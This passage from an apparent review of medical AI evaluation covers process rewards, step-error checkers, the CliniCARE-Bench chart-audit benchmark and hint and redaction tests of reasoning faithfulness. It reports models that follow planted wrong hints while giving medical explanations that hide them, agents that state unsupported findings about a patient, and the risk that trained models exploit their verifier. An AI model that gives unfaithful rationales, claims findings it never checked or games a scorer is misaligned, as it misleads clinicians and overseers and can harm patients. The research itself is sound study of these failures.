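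The trained models also met more of the criteria, but their training had used those same criteria. Even so, the 4B model scored only 19.1% for assessing its decision. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria and still make unsupported claims.

*MedCEG* (December 2025) rewards a model for reproducing a reference chain of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rationale for each case, and the developers kept it if the answer was correct. Three other models broke the rationale into links, such as "biopsy confirms cancer", and a program kept the links that at least two of the models found. The program then removed links that did not lead to the conclusion, and any direct link that skipped steps the other links spelled out.

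The reward has three parts besides those for a correct answer and the right format. They measure the share of reference concepts that appear, the share of reference links that appear, and the share of reference links in the largest connected group. For the antibiotic dose, the reference might have four links: creatinine gives a clearance of 37, 37 is below the threshold, a value below the threshold halves the dose, and half the dose is 500 mg. A rationale that omits the second link contains three of the four, so it scores 0.75 for links. It scores only 0.5 for connection, because the gap separates the first link from the last two and the largest group has two of the four links. None of the three parts directly penalizes false extra claims.

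The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 41.0% on three benchmarks similar to the training data and 53.4% on three others. Training it to imitate written-out evidence chains raised these averages to 53.2% and 61.9%, and the reward stage raised them to 56.9% and 64.5%. (These averages are calculated from the individual scores, and some differ from the averages that *MedCEG* reports.) Most of the improvement came before the reward stage. *MedCEG* reports that rewarding only answers at that stage produced marginal gains.

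A comparison with AlphaMed-8B, which was trained only on answers, is more informative about reasoning. Both models scored 75.41% on MedQA, but a panel of three judge models consistently rated AlphaMed's reasoning lower, even though the panel saw only cases with correct answers. The panel's scores are approximate, coming within half a point of human experts' scores 73.6% of the time on criteria worth about two points each. The reference chains are also incomplete. In 1,000 cases with a source paper, Gemini's rationales contained 82% of the paper's key evidence.

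Murphy and Saenz studied agents that have to gather information before acting. In their simulated emergency cases, MedGemma, a small medical model, could request any of 18 findings before choosing an action. Each request lowered the score by 0.03, so an action worth 0.90 scored 0.81 after three requests. The researchers wrote the simulator, so they could calculate the best sequence of requests for every case.

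One version of the model received only this final reward. Another also received credit during the run (a dense reward) for each question that reduced uncertainty about how ill the patient was. The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely. If a patient is equally likely to be moderately or severely ill, entropy is 0.69. If an answer makes one of these 90% likely, entropy falls to 0.33. They multiplied the reduction by 0.2, so this question would earn 0.07, more than the penalty for asking it. They removed the extra credit when they tested the models on 60 new cases.

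| Model | Average reward | Moderate cases with a near-optimal run among 12 | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.251 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Final reward only | 0.285 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Dense reward | 0.313 | 67% | 2.1 |

The best possible policy asks about 3.9 questions. With only the final reward, the model received more reward by asking fewer questions. For one high-risk patient, it most often asked a single question and admitted the patient, whereas the best policy obtained four findings and started emergency treatment. The dense reward gave better results across three training runs, although the ranges for average reward overlapped and the model still asked too few questions. The test set had only two high-risk patients, too few to determine whether either method is safer for them.

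Dense rewards did not always help. In a simulated dosing task, the same weight of 0.2 made the model ask too many questions and lowered its average reward. A weight of 0.1 brought the number of questions close to the ideal, but the average reward was still slightly lower than with the final reward alone. In a prescription-renewal task, MedGemma first learned a careful routine from examples. Reinforcement learning then cut its average number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3 with the final reward and to 1.6 with the dense one. Average reward rose in both cases, but results for the seven high-risk patients got worse.

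The case for rewarding reasoning steps during training is reasonable but depends heavily on the task. This training also makes the finished model harder to check, because the model has learned to satisfy a particular verifier, and that verifier's approval is then weaker evidence of sound reasoning. Murphy and Saenz warn that a model able to exploit an exact scoring rule may exploit a learned one too. A hospital would need to check the model with a verifier that wasn't used in training.

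### Finding the wrong step

MedPRMBench tests error detection directly. It has 6,500 questions, each with one correct chain of reasoning and one flawed chain, and 86 physicians helped review the material. The flawed chains contain 14 types of error. In one example, step 5 contains an invented blood test result and steps 8 and 9 rely on it, but the final diagnosis is correct, so a verifier that checked only the answer would pass the chain.

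The main score averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising right ones. Each combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of target steps it finds. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 75.4%, among 20 general and medical models that received only instructions. Meditron3-8B, a small medical model, found fewer than one in ten of the wrong steps.

Zheng and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on similar damaged chains. It scored 86.6% and located the first error in 89% of cases. When physicians reviewed the training labels, the share of errors the model found rose by 6.55 percentage points, and its false alarm rate on undamaged chains fell from 5.6% to 2.1%.

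Even this checker missed nearly half of the errors in which a chain skipped a necessary earlier step, and about a third of those in which the chain left out a safety check. Both kinds of error are omissions, so the chain may contain no false sentence to flag. Extra training examples raised detection by 7.4 points for skipped steps and 20.2 points for missing safety checks.

The trained checker will probably do worse on real cases than on this test, because the same process produced its training and test errors. The test also contains few minor errors, since 97% of the damaged chains have major or critical ones under the benchmark's rules.

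### When most steps are right

Errors may be much rarer in actual use than in a test set built to contain them. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and 5% are wrong. A checker has 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of wrong steps) and 90% specificity (it passes 90% of right ones).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right steps | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

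Only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, or about 30%. The checker is no worse than before, but there are 19 right steps for every wrong one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. The share of correct flags would be 89% if half the steps were wrong, and about 7% if 1% were wrong.

False alarms add up over a long trace. If they occur independently, a trace with ten sound steps has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With 27 steps, the average number of tool calls in PhysicianBench, the chance is 94%. A doctor who finds a warning on almost every trace will soon stop reading the warnings. In the 1,000-step example, raising specificity to 98% would make 68% of the flags correct, a much larger improvement than perfect sensitivity would bring.

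The same checker could still help with exam questions, where a vote among 32 traces can produce the right answer despite many wrong verdicts, as long as the checker rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. A doctor deciding about one patient has only one trace and one set of flags, so voting can't make up for the checker's errors.

### Mistakes the verifier shares

Voting and verification both work best when mistakes are independent. Suppose the generator omits the factor for women in three of five traces for a patient whose true clearance is 45. Those three traces give about 53 and recommend the full dose. If the verifier learned the same incomplete formula, it will pass those three and reject the two correct ones. The three-to-two vote for the wrong dose then becomes unanimous, which makes the result look more trustworthy.

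Med-TIV's results are consistent with this concern but don't settle it. With Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, the verifier built on the same model did about 3.5 points worse than the one built on Llama. Either shared mistakes or Llama's better medical knowledge could explain the difference. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to count how often each verifier accepts the errors that its own base model makes.

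A conventional program avoids the problem for steps that follow fixed rules. *Beyond Outcome Verification* uses one for risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers judge whether flaws in a trial could have distorted its result. Published guidelines set out the criteria and the order of decisions, so a program can check each step. Training with these checks gave F1 scores up to 6.5% higher than training on final answers alone. Murphy and Saenz suggest similar checks for dose calculations, drug interactions and contraindications. Such a check would catch the missing factor every time, whatever the language models had learned.

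Both kinds of checker depend on the facts they receive. An exam question states all the patient facts the verifier needs, but an agent has to find them in a chart. If it uses a creatinine result from March instead of this morning's, the dose can be wrong even when the formula and medical reasoning are correct. Med-TIV can search textbooks and research abstracts, but it can't open the patient's record, which it would need to detect this mistake.

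## Audits of logged investigations in patient records

Researchers can check how an agent uses a patient's chart by running the record system themselves. They load real, anonymised records into it, give the agent a fixed set of tools, and log every request and result. They can then compare the log with the agent's account of what it looked at.

### A record system that logs every request

Chatrath and colleagues built CliniCARE-Bench, released in August 2026, on MIMIC-IV, a research database covering 364,627 patients of one academic medical centre. The agent's tools retrieve one patient's notes, laboratory results, vital signs, medicines, scans and orders. If those tools fall short, the agent can send a limited read-only query to the database, which the harness logs separately. The agent can also run calculations in a closed programming environment that saves the commands and their outputs,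 and search a library of guidelines and quality rules in which every passage has a document name and line numbers. It has no web access and no other route to the data.

The benchmark's scoring rules give credit for a claim about method, such as having checked the medicine list, only if the log supports it. If the report and the log differ, the judge grades the actions recorded in the log. The audit does not use the model's chain of thought, so it also works for models whose developers keep that text private.

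### Four verdicts

The benchmark has 25 scenarios, each an audit question that clinicians helped to write, and 30 patients for each scenario. The agent has to choose one of four verdicts. One scenario, for example, is about whether a patient left hospital with a significant, unintended change to their medicines:

- Yes: the discharge list omits a long-term medicine, say, and the record gives no reason.
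- No: the lists match, or every difference is trivial or has a documented reason.
- Indeterminate, lack of data: the record has no list of home medicines, or no discharge list.
- Indeterminate, medically ambiguous: the lists differ, but nothing in the record shows whether the doctor meant to make the change.

The two indeterminate verdicts need different follow-up. Someone may be able to find a missing list, but an expert has to judge an ambiguous change, because more searching won't settle it.

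### Required and prohibited actions

Each scenario also has a list of four to nine required actions and three to eight prohibited ones, and clinicians gave each a weight of 1 or 2. The prohibited actions are shortcuts, such as inferring that something happened from a billing code alone, or claiming a cause that the record does not support. Every run gets a process score:

process score = (points for required actions done − points for prohibited actions committed) ÷ (points available for required actions)

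A negative score counts as zero. In a made-up list for the dosing case, the agent earns 2 points for finding today's creatinine, 1 for calculating the clearance, 1 for checking allergies and 2 for checking other medicines, and loses 2 for copying an old dose. An agent that checks allergies and medicines but copies last year's dose scores (1 + 2 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.17, even if that dose, 500 mg, is right.

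The benchmark's main measure, defect-free accuracy, is simpler. It is the share of runs, excluding the few without a readable report, in which the verdict is correct and the agent committed no prohibited action. The copied dose would count as correct under ordinary accuracy but not under this measure. However, defect-free accuracy doesn't penalise omissions, so an agent that guesses the right verdict without doing any of the required work still gets full credit if it takes no prohibited shortcut.

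A language model grades the runs because many criteria require judgement. When five judge models graded the runs, 16% of the criteria were contested, and agreement beyond chance was about 0.65. An independent expert audit had already flagged the most contested criteria as poorly specified.

### Where the reference verdicts come from

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 750 charts using the full rules for each verdict. The tested systems see only part of those rules. The three models agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183, where the majority verdict stood. They gave three different verdicts on the remaining 11, which went to clinicians.

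Clinicians then reviewed a sample of 75 cases. The reference matched their verdict in 64 of the 70 cases where the models had a majority (91%, kappa 0.87), including all 46 unanimous cases but only 18 of the 24 split ones. If a quarter of all 183 split verdicts are wrong, as in the sample, then about 46 of the benchmark's answers are wrong, or 6% of the total. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it is larger than the gap between any two neighbouring systems in the results.

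These clinicians read the models' reports rather than the charts. Chatrath and colleagues chose this design so that reviewers could concentrate on medical judgement and leave data extraction to the models, but if all three models missed the same note, the clinician would miss it too. Two clinicians reviewed each of another 25 cases and agreed on 80% of verdicts (kappa 0.69). Each agreed more closely with the reference (0.87 and 0.81), but they had formed their views from the same reports that produced it.

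### Results for 16 systems

Chatrath and colleagues tested ten commercial models, each in its maker's own harness, and six open-weight models, which anyone can download, in a shared harness. Over-commitment is the rate at which a system answered yes or no when the correct verdict was indeterminate. Over-abstention is the rate at which it gave an indeterminate verdict when the case had a definite answer.

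| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Over-commitment | Over-abstention | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% | 0.064 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% | 30.7% | 10.8% | 0.046 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 31.3% | 12.0% | 0.194 |
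| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.9% | 59.1% | 38.0% | 7.3% | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 11.2% | 0.256 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.9% | 60.0% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 0.262 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% | 65.6% | 36.7% | 11.2% | 0.153 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.7% | 58.3% | 52.0% | 7.8% | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 9.7% | 0.192 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 60.8% | 39.3% | 16.5% | 0.229 |
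| Kimi K2.7 Code | 66.5% | 54.1% | 52.7% | 10.5% | 0.156 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4% | 56.1% | 52.7% | 12.2% | 0.215 |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 10.5% | 0.191 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% | 14.0% | 0.187 |

Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Excluding runs with a prohibited action lowered each system's accuracy by between 4.8 and 14.8 percentage points. This removed about one in sixteen of GPT-5.5's correct verdicts and about one in five of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

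The unequal losses changed the ranking, mostly in the middle. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from seventh to twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Luna rose from twelfth to seventh. The top two systems kept their places, and the same four systems stayed at the bottom. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall is consistent with its other results. It consulted 69% of the required record sources, while every other system consulted at least 81%, and its reports covered only 60% of the required findings.

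Small differences in the table mean little, since chance alone can move a score by a point or two with 750 cases. The ranking also varied greatly between scenarios, and 14 of the 16 systems came first or tied for first on at least one. Average accuracy was 92% for judging whether care in a patient's last days matched their documented wishes, but 37% on a pneumonia scenario. GPT-5.4-mini did best on the pneumonia scenario but ranked fourteenth overall. A hospital that wants an agent for one kind of audit would learn more from testing it on that audit than from the overall ranking.

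### A patient whose fluid nobody sampled

One case concerns a patient with cirrhosis who arrived with hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by toxins that build up when the liver fails. An episode usually has a trigger, and doctors treat the episode by treating the trigger. The audit question is whether the record shows a trigger and whether the doctors checked for the likely ones.

The systems did find evidence of triggers. Chatrath and colleagues explain in a post about the benchmark that the patient had stopped taking the medicine that clears the toxins, and had abnormal electrolytes and injured kidneys. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen. Infection of this fluid is the most dangerous possible trigger, and ruling it out requires a needle sample. Nobody took one during the admission, so the reference verdict is lack of data.

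Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%, and twelve of those answers were yes. Seven systems declared the fluid free of infection without a fluid result, which was prohibited. They relied on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tests the fluid. No system confirmed, as required, that the doctors had evaluated the main candidates.

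GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to earn credit for flagging the missing work-up, and it committed no prohibited action, but it answered no with 88% confidence. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus gave the correct verdict but met none of the requirements. Because they also avoided the prohibited actions, all three count as successes under defect-free accuracy, despite process scores of zero.

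A clinician could dispute the reference verdict. Stopping the medicine is a standard trigger, so "yes" is a reasonable answer to whether the record contains one. It is wrong here only because the scenario also requires a proper check of the other candidates. The seven systems' statement about infection was unsupported whichever verdict is right, and a doctor who believed it might not order the test.

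### Abstaining on the wrong cases

Seven of the 16 systems abstained more often than the reference, although Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too little. Their reason is that every system had a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention. But only 150 of the 750 cases call for abstention, so a lower rate of over-abstention can still produce more errors. Claude Opus 5, for example, gave a definite answer on 48 of those 150 cases and abstained on 63 of the other 600, so it abstained 165 times in total, compared with 150 for the reference.

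Those seven systems abstain often enough, but on the wrong cases, so telling them to be more cautious in general would probably not help. More specific guidance might help a little. In an earlier version of the benchmark, prompts that explained ambiguity better roughly tripled the share of ambiguous cases that systems recognised, but overall accuracy stayed flat.

An agent can also correctly abstain without evidence that the question is unanswerable. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with pairs of questions that differ in one condition, where the record supports an answer to only one of the two. One unsupported question asks for the first insulin dose given after a patient's potassium first rose above 6.0. The record shows insulin at 09:00 and the high potassium at 10:00, with no insulin afterwards. An agent that reports the 09:00 dose has found a real entry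 but ignored the order of events. To succeed, an agent must decline to answer and must have retrieved evidence that no such dose exists.

On 1,008 test pairs, seven models had an average success rate of 62.2% on the supported questions and 37.9% on the unsupported ones. GPT-4.1, an older model, declined to answer 80.6% of the unsupported questions, but only about a third of those refusals were backed by evidence, so its success rate was 28.5%. Counting refusals alone would have made it look nearly three times as reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate on unsupported questions, 58.4%.

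### Confidence and citations

A reviewer with limited time might check only the reports in which an agent states low confidence. This works if the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by grouping reports into bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of reports. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in 60 reports, of which 75% are right, and 70% confidence in another 40, of which 65% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

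In CliniCARE-Bench, the error ranged from 0.046 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.262 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The three Gemini systems had the highest errors, partly because they used only a few different confidence values. The error is an average, so a system with a low error can still be confident in a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was 90% confident in its wrong answer about the patient with cirrhosis.

Citations give a reviewer something more concrete to check. The agents almost never invented record numbers. At least 98.5% of the identifiers in their reports matched records they had retrieved. The cited evidence supported 87% to 97% of clinical claims, and most of the rest went beyond the evidence rather than contradicting it.

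The agents handled guidelines less well. Each scenario has one to four governing documents, and the agents cited only 41% to 70% of them. Depending on the system, the cited passages supported 47% to 81% of the claims attached to them. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 303 policy citations that led to no real passage, while GPT-5.5 produced none.

Chatrath and colleagues argue that the harness largely determines whether a claim can be traced to evidence. Support for clinical claims averaged 96.5% in OpenAI's harness and 87.7% in Anthropic's, with little variation among the models within each. But each company's harness ran only that company's models, so the models themselves could explain the difference. The grader was also an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. The researchers ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in three harnesses, but they report only its accuracy, process score and resource use. To settle the question, they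 would need to measure citation support for the same model in different harnesses.

### Running the same case again

Five systems attempted 148 of the cases three times each to check whether they gave the same answers when rerun. These cases include extra ones that call for abstention, so the scores are not comparable with the main results. Avg@3 is average accuracy over the three attempts, and pass^3 is the share of cases that a system got right all three times.

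If a system is right 72% of the time and its errors are random, it should get 37% of cases (0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72) right three times in a row. The actual figures were much higher.

| System | avg@3 | pass^3 if errors were random | Actual pass^3 | Same wrong verdict three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 38% | 64.2% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 38% | 60.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 37% | 63.5% | 13.5% |
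| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 35% | 59.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 22% | 48.0% | 20.9% |

The high pass^3 scores mean that a system tends to succeed and fail on the same cases each time. Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong in 27.3% of attempts. More than half of those wrong answers came from cases where it gave the same wrong verdict all three times, so re-running it would not have exposed them. When its three attempts agreed, the shared verdict was wrong 19% of the time.

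Disagreement between attempts is more informative than agreement. In cases where Claude Opus 4.8 changed its verdict, each attempt had only about a 42% chance of being right. A hospital could reasonably send such cases to a clinician, but three matching answers should give it little reassurance.

The gap between avg@3 and pass^3 comes from cases on which a system's attempts differ, and repeated errors keep it small. In their post, Chatrath and colleagues mistakenly attribute the gap mostly to repeated wrong answers, but a case that a system always gets wrong adds nothing to either measure.

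Results are less stable on some other tasks. In *EHR-RobustGym*, GPT-5.4 answered 82.4% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts but only 44.5% in all four, a gap of 38 points. The gap in CliniCARE-Bench was 17 to 24 points over three attempts. The extra attempt explains some of the difference, but re-running probably exposes more errors when an agent writes its own database queries than when it chooses among four verdicts.

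Longer reasoning did not help either. When Chatrath and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to high, it wrote 72% more text and its accuracy rose by 0.7 points, well within the range expected by chance.

### Where runs go wrong

Several groups have sorted failed runs by type of error. Their categories and units differ, so the percentages in this table are not comparable across rows.

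| Test | What the researchers classified | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| EHR-Complex | More than 3,800 failed runs | Faulty query logic, failed lookups of medical codes, misunderstood questions |
| EHR-RobustGym | 12,096 successful and failed runs by six models | For GPT-5.4, query logic (27.0% of errors) and clinical interpretation (25.2%) |
| MedCTA | First failure in each of 1,926 runs by 18 models | Breaking the tool-calling format (58.3%), choosing the wrong tool (41.6%) |
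| CliniCARE-Bench | Errors that clinicians found in the reference models' reports on 75 cases | Misapplied criteria (38%), missed evidence (24%) |

In *EHR-Complex*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents write database queries and code to answer questions about MIMIC-IV records. The best model answered 62.3% of the 3,915 test questions correctly. Kimi K2.5 scored 85% on questions about one patient but only 40% on questions about groups of patients, and GPT-4.1's score fell from 69% to 25%. For a question about a group, the agent must apply the same chain of conditions to every patient, so one faulty condition can make the whole result wrong. This is a particular problem for research agents, whose claims need separate checks on where each number came from.

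Many of these errors produce no warning. In *EHR-RobustGym*, GPT-5.4 failed on about 44% of the unsupported questions. Nearly all of those failures (42.4% of the unsupported questions) came in runs where every tool call worked. The database returned what the agent requested, but the agent had requested the wrong thing or misread the result. A hospital that monitored its agent only for software errors would have missed these failures.

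Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MedCTA*, found the opposite pattern, with the agent making fewer tool calls than the reference solution in 99.2% of runs. Their 107 tasks involve medical images and scanned reports, and the agent has five tools for jobs such as describing an image or reading its text. The best system scored 31.5%. When the researchers told each model which tool to use next, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 31.3% to 66.4% and GPT-5.4's from 31.5% to 49.5%.

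Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about the medicine but can't manage the tools. The harness may be partly responsible. GPT-5.4 made a median of 52 tool calls per case in CliniCARE-Bench, where it ran in OpenAI's own harness, so it can sustain a long investigation. In *MedCTA* it scored 60.7% when it looked at the images and answered without tools, which is higher than it scored even when it was told which tools to use. The 58.3% figure for format failures therefore may not apply to the same models in a different harness.

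Counting only the first failure also misses whatever would have gone wrong later. Claude Opus 4.6 still failed about a third of the tasks after the researchers had chosen its tools. Researchers can use an error count to decide where to start repairs, but not to predict how much the repairs will improve the whole system.

In 2025, Bedi and colleagues found evidence of this problem in multi-agent systems, where several agents divide up the work on a case. They used a diagnostic test also drawn from MIMIC-IV. According to Chatrath and colleagues' summary of the study, improvements in the component measures did not reliably predict the accuracy of the whole system. A developer who replaces one agent with a better one therefore has to test the whole system again.

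### How far the audits reach

The CliniCARE-Bench results depend heavily on the models that helped produce them. GPT-5.5 supplied one of the three votes on each reference verdict, served as the main grader, and ranked first. Gemini 3.1 Pro also supplied a vote and was ranked. Chatrath and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5's vote made no difference in the 556 unanimous cases. But in the 183 split cases, where clinicians disagreed with the reference most often, a system that shares a reference model's tendencies may gain an advantage.

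The records come from one hospital and date from 2008 to 2019. The researchers deliberately included many difficult and incomplete cases, so the error rates do not predict what a hospital would see in ordinary use. Because every admission was over before the audit began, the benchmark can't test whether an agent working during the cirrhosis patient's stay would have asked for a fluid sample.

Each new audit question also needs its own rules. Two clinicians vetted each of the 25 scenarios, but some criteria were still too vague for judges to apply consistently. A hospital could write such rules for a few audits it repeats often, but could hardly write them for every question a doctor might ask an agent.

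Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and so benefits if hospitals decide they need more evaluation. That is a good reason to want another group to repeat the results, though it doesn't make them wrong. The code is public, and the researchers plan to release the patient data to approved users.

Even a complete log does not show which evidence affected the verdict. Chatrath and colleagues removed the library of guidelines and re-ran five systems on 148 cases. Accuracy fell for two systems, rose for two and stayed the same for one, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models may already have known the guidelines from training, or the questions may have stated enough of the rules. In either case, an agent can open a guideline and cite the right passage even if it would have reached the same verdict without the guideline.

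## Experiments that test whether stated reasons drive the answer

Researchers use perturbation tests to find out what made an agent choose its answer, because logs and rubric scores don't show this. One such test is rerunning the dosing agent with a lower creatinine.

Much of this work follows Turpin and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They steered models towards particular answers by adding features to the prompts. According to Jiang and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned those features. In 2025 Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also justify answers after the fact on realistic prompts with no such features added, and that the rate varies widely between models.

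What a perturbation test can establish depends on what the researcher changes:

- A fact that the rationale cites. If the answer stays the same without it, the fact may not have mattered.
- The chain of thought itself. The researcher deletes a step or inserts a mistake, and the model finishes from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that step.
- A cue that should not matter, such as the position of the right option in a list. If the cue changes the answer and the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale has left out a cause.

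Planted cues give the clearest evidence of unfaithfulness, because the researcher knows what changed the answer and can look for it in the model's stated reasoning. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a fact can matter even when other details in the case can take its place. Every experiment also needs a control in which the model answers the unaltered question again, because models usually choose their words partly at random and some answers will change anyway.

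### Hiding the passages a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. In the first experiment, each model answered a question in up to five steps. Each step had to contain a reason and an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with a marker for redacted text and ran the model again on the altered question.

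They calculated four measures:

- Causal density is the share of a question's steps whose redaction changes the answer, averaged over all questions.
- Damage is the share of redactions that make the answer wrong, among questions the model first got right.
- Rescue is the share of redactions that make the answer right, among questions it first got wrong.
- Net flip is damage minus rescue.

Suppose the antibiotic case is an exam question, and the model correctly answers 500 mg. Its five steps quote, in turn, the patient's age, weight, creatinine and blood thinner, and the guideline. Hiding the creatinine changes the answer to 1,000 mg, and hiding any of the others changes nothing. Causal density and damage are therefore both 1 in 5, or 0.2. On another question, the model starts with a wrong answer. Two of the five redactions make it right, one leads to a different wrong answer and two change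 nothing, so density is 0.6 and rescue is 0.4. Over both questions, density averages 0.4, and net flip, which is damage minus rescue, is 0.2 − 0.4, or −0.2.

The results for the three models were:

| Model | Accuracy on full questions | Accuracy after one redaction | Causal density | Damage | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 78% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
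| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 84% | 11% | 9% | 22% |

Removing steps from the rationales changed the answer about one time in ten. For every model, removal helped more often than it harmed, which Afolabi and colleagues take as likely evidence, though not proof, that the rationales were unfaithful.

The table contradicts the first part of that conclusion, because accuracy fell for all three models. Damage and rescue are rates for groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 first got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, so a damage rate of 5% affects more answers than a rescue rate of 31%. With one redaction per question, about 5 of its right answers would become wrong and 2 or 3 of its wrong answers would become right. For Claude the figures are about 9 and 2, and for Gemini about 8 and 2. (The paper's text puts Claude's fall in accuracy at 1 point, but its table gives 8, which is what the damage and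 rescue rates imply.)

### What a density of 10% means

The redaction test removes the passage of the question that a reasoning step quotes, and the model then reasons again from the start. Jiang and colleagues describe this as removing reasoning steps, but the test changes the question, so it measures whether the answer depends on the quoted passage. A model that ignored its own chain of thought could still get a high density if it took the answer directly from the quoted facts.

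Removing a reason the model really used can also leave the answer unchanged if the question contains other evidence for it. The paper's printed example describes a baby boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare inherited immune disorder. The first redaction hides the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence mentions that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so the model loses almost no information. Even removing every mention of the infections would leave the other findings. A doctor who used all the findings would also give the same diagnosis without one of them.

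Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that hiding one passage at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the reasons matter, so they propose hiding several at once. If the answer stays the same when the passages on the infections, the hair and the blood cells are hidden one at a time, but changes when all three are hidden together, the model was using at least some of them.

Another problem with the high rescue rates is that they come from only 8 to 14 questions per model. Only ChatGPT-5's net flip had a confidence interval entirely below zero (−0.54 to −0.02). A model's wrong answers are also likely to be unstable, so they may change when the model is rerun, even with nothing redacted. The published rates imply that ChatGPT-5 changed its answer after more than half of the redactions on the 8 questions it got wrong, compared with about 5% of those on the other 92.

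The paper describes no control in which the models answered the unredacted questions a second time. If such a rerun changed 6% of answers, the redactions would account for only about 4 of the 10 percentage points of causal density. The paper's other experiments, which used the same 100 questions with differently worded instructions, give a rough idea of how much answers vary. Even without redactions or misleading cues, each model's accuracy varied by 2 or 3 points. The share of individual answers that changed could be larger, since changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out.

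The redaction marker could also affect the answer by itself, because exam questions don't normally have pieces missing. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier research in which such markers made little difference, but they want to repeat the test with neutral filler text.

For these reasons, the 10% figure means that these models seldom depended on any single quoted passage of an exam question, partly because of how people write exam questions. It doesn't mean that nine in ten stated reasons had no effect on the answer.

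### Planting a wrong answer

The second experiment used the position of the right option as a cue. Each model saw three worked examples in which the answer was always B, and then a new question. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time, which suggests that the examples had not biased them towards B. No explanation mentioned position, but this is not evidence of unfaithfulness, because a faithful explanation need not mention a cue that had no effect.

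Gemini, however, was 80% accurate when the right answer was B and 97% accurate when it was elsewhere. It may have been avoiding B after it appeared three times in a row. Afolabi and colleagues treat accuracy as broadly stable and do not investigate this, but if Gemini did avoid B for that reason and its explanations left this out, they would also be incomplete.

In the third experiment, the researchers added a line to the question saying that a particular option was correct. The models' accuracy was 99% or 100% when this hint was right, and they usually followed it when it was wrong.

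| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Explanations that mentioned a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The hint test gives much stronger evidence than the redaction test. When given a hint pointing to a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 switched from its no-hint answer to that option 72 times in 100, and Gemini did so 82 times. Random variation can't plausibly explain changes that large. The models' explanations gave medical reasons for the new answers and didn't mention the hint.

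When the hint was wrong, Claude mentioned it about half the time. It followed the wrong hint in 80% of cases, both when it mentioned the hint and when it didn't. When the hint was right, Claude never mentioned it, even though the hint changed 11 of its answers.

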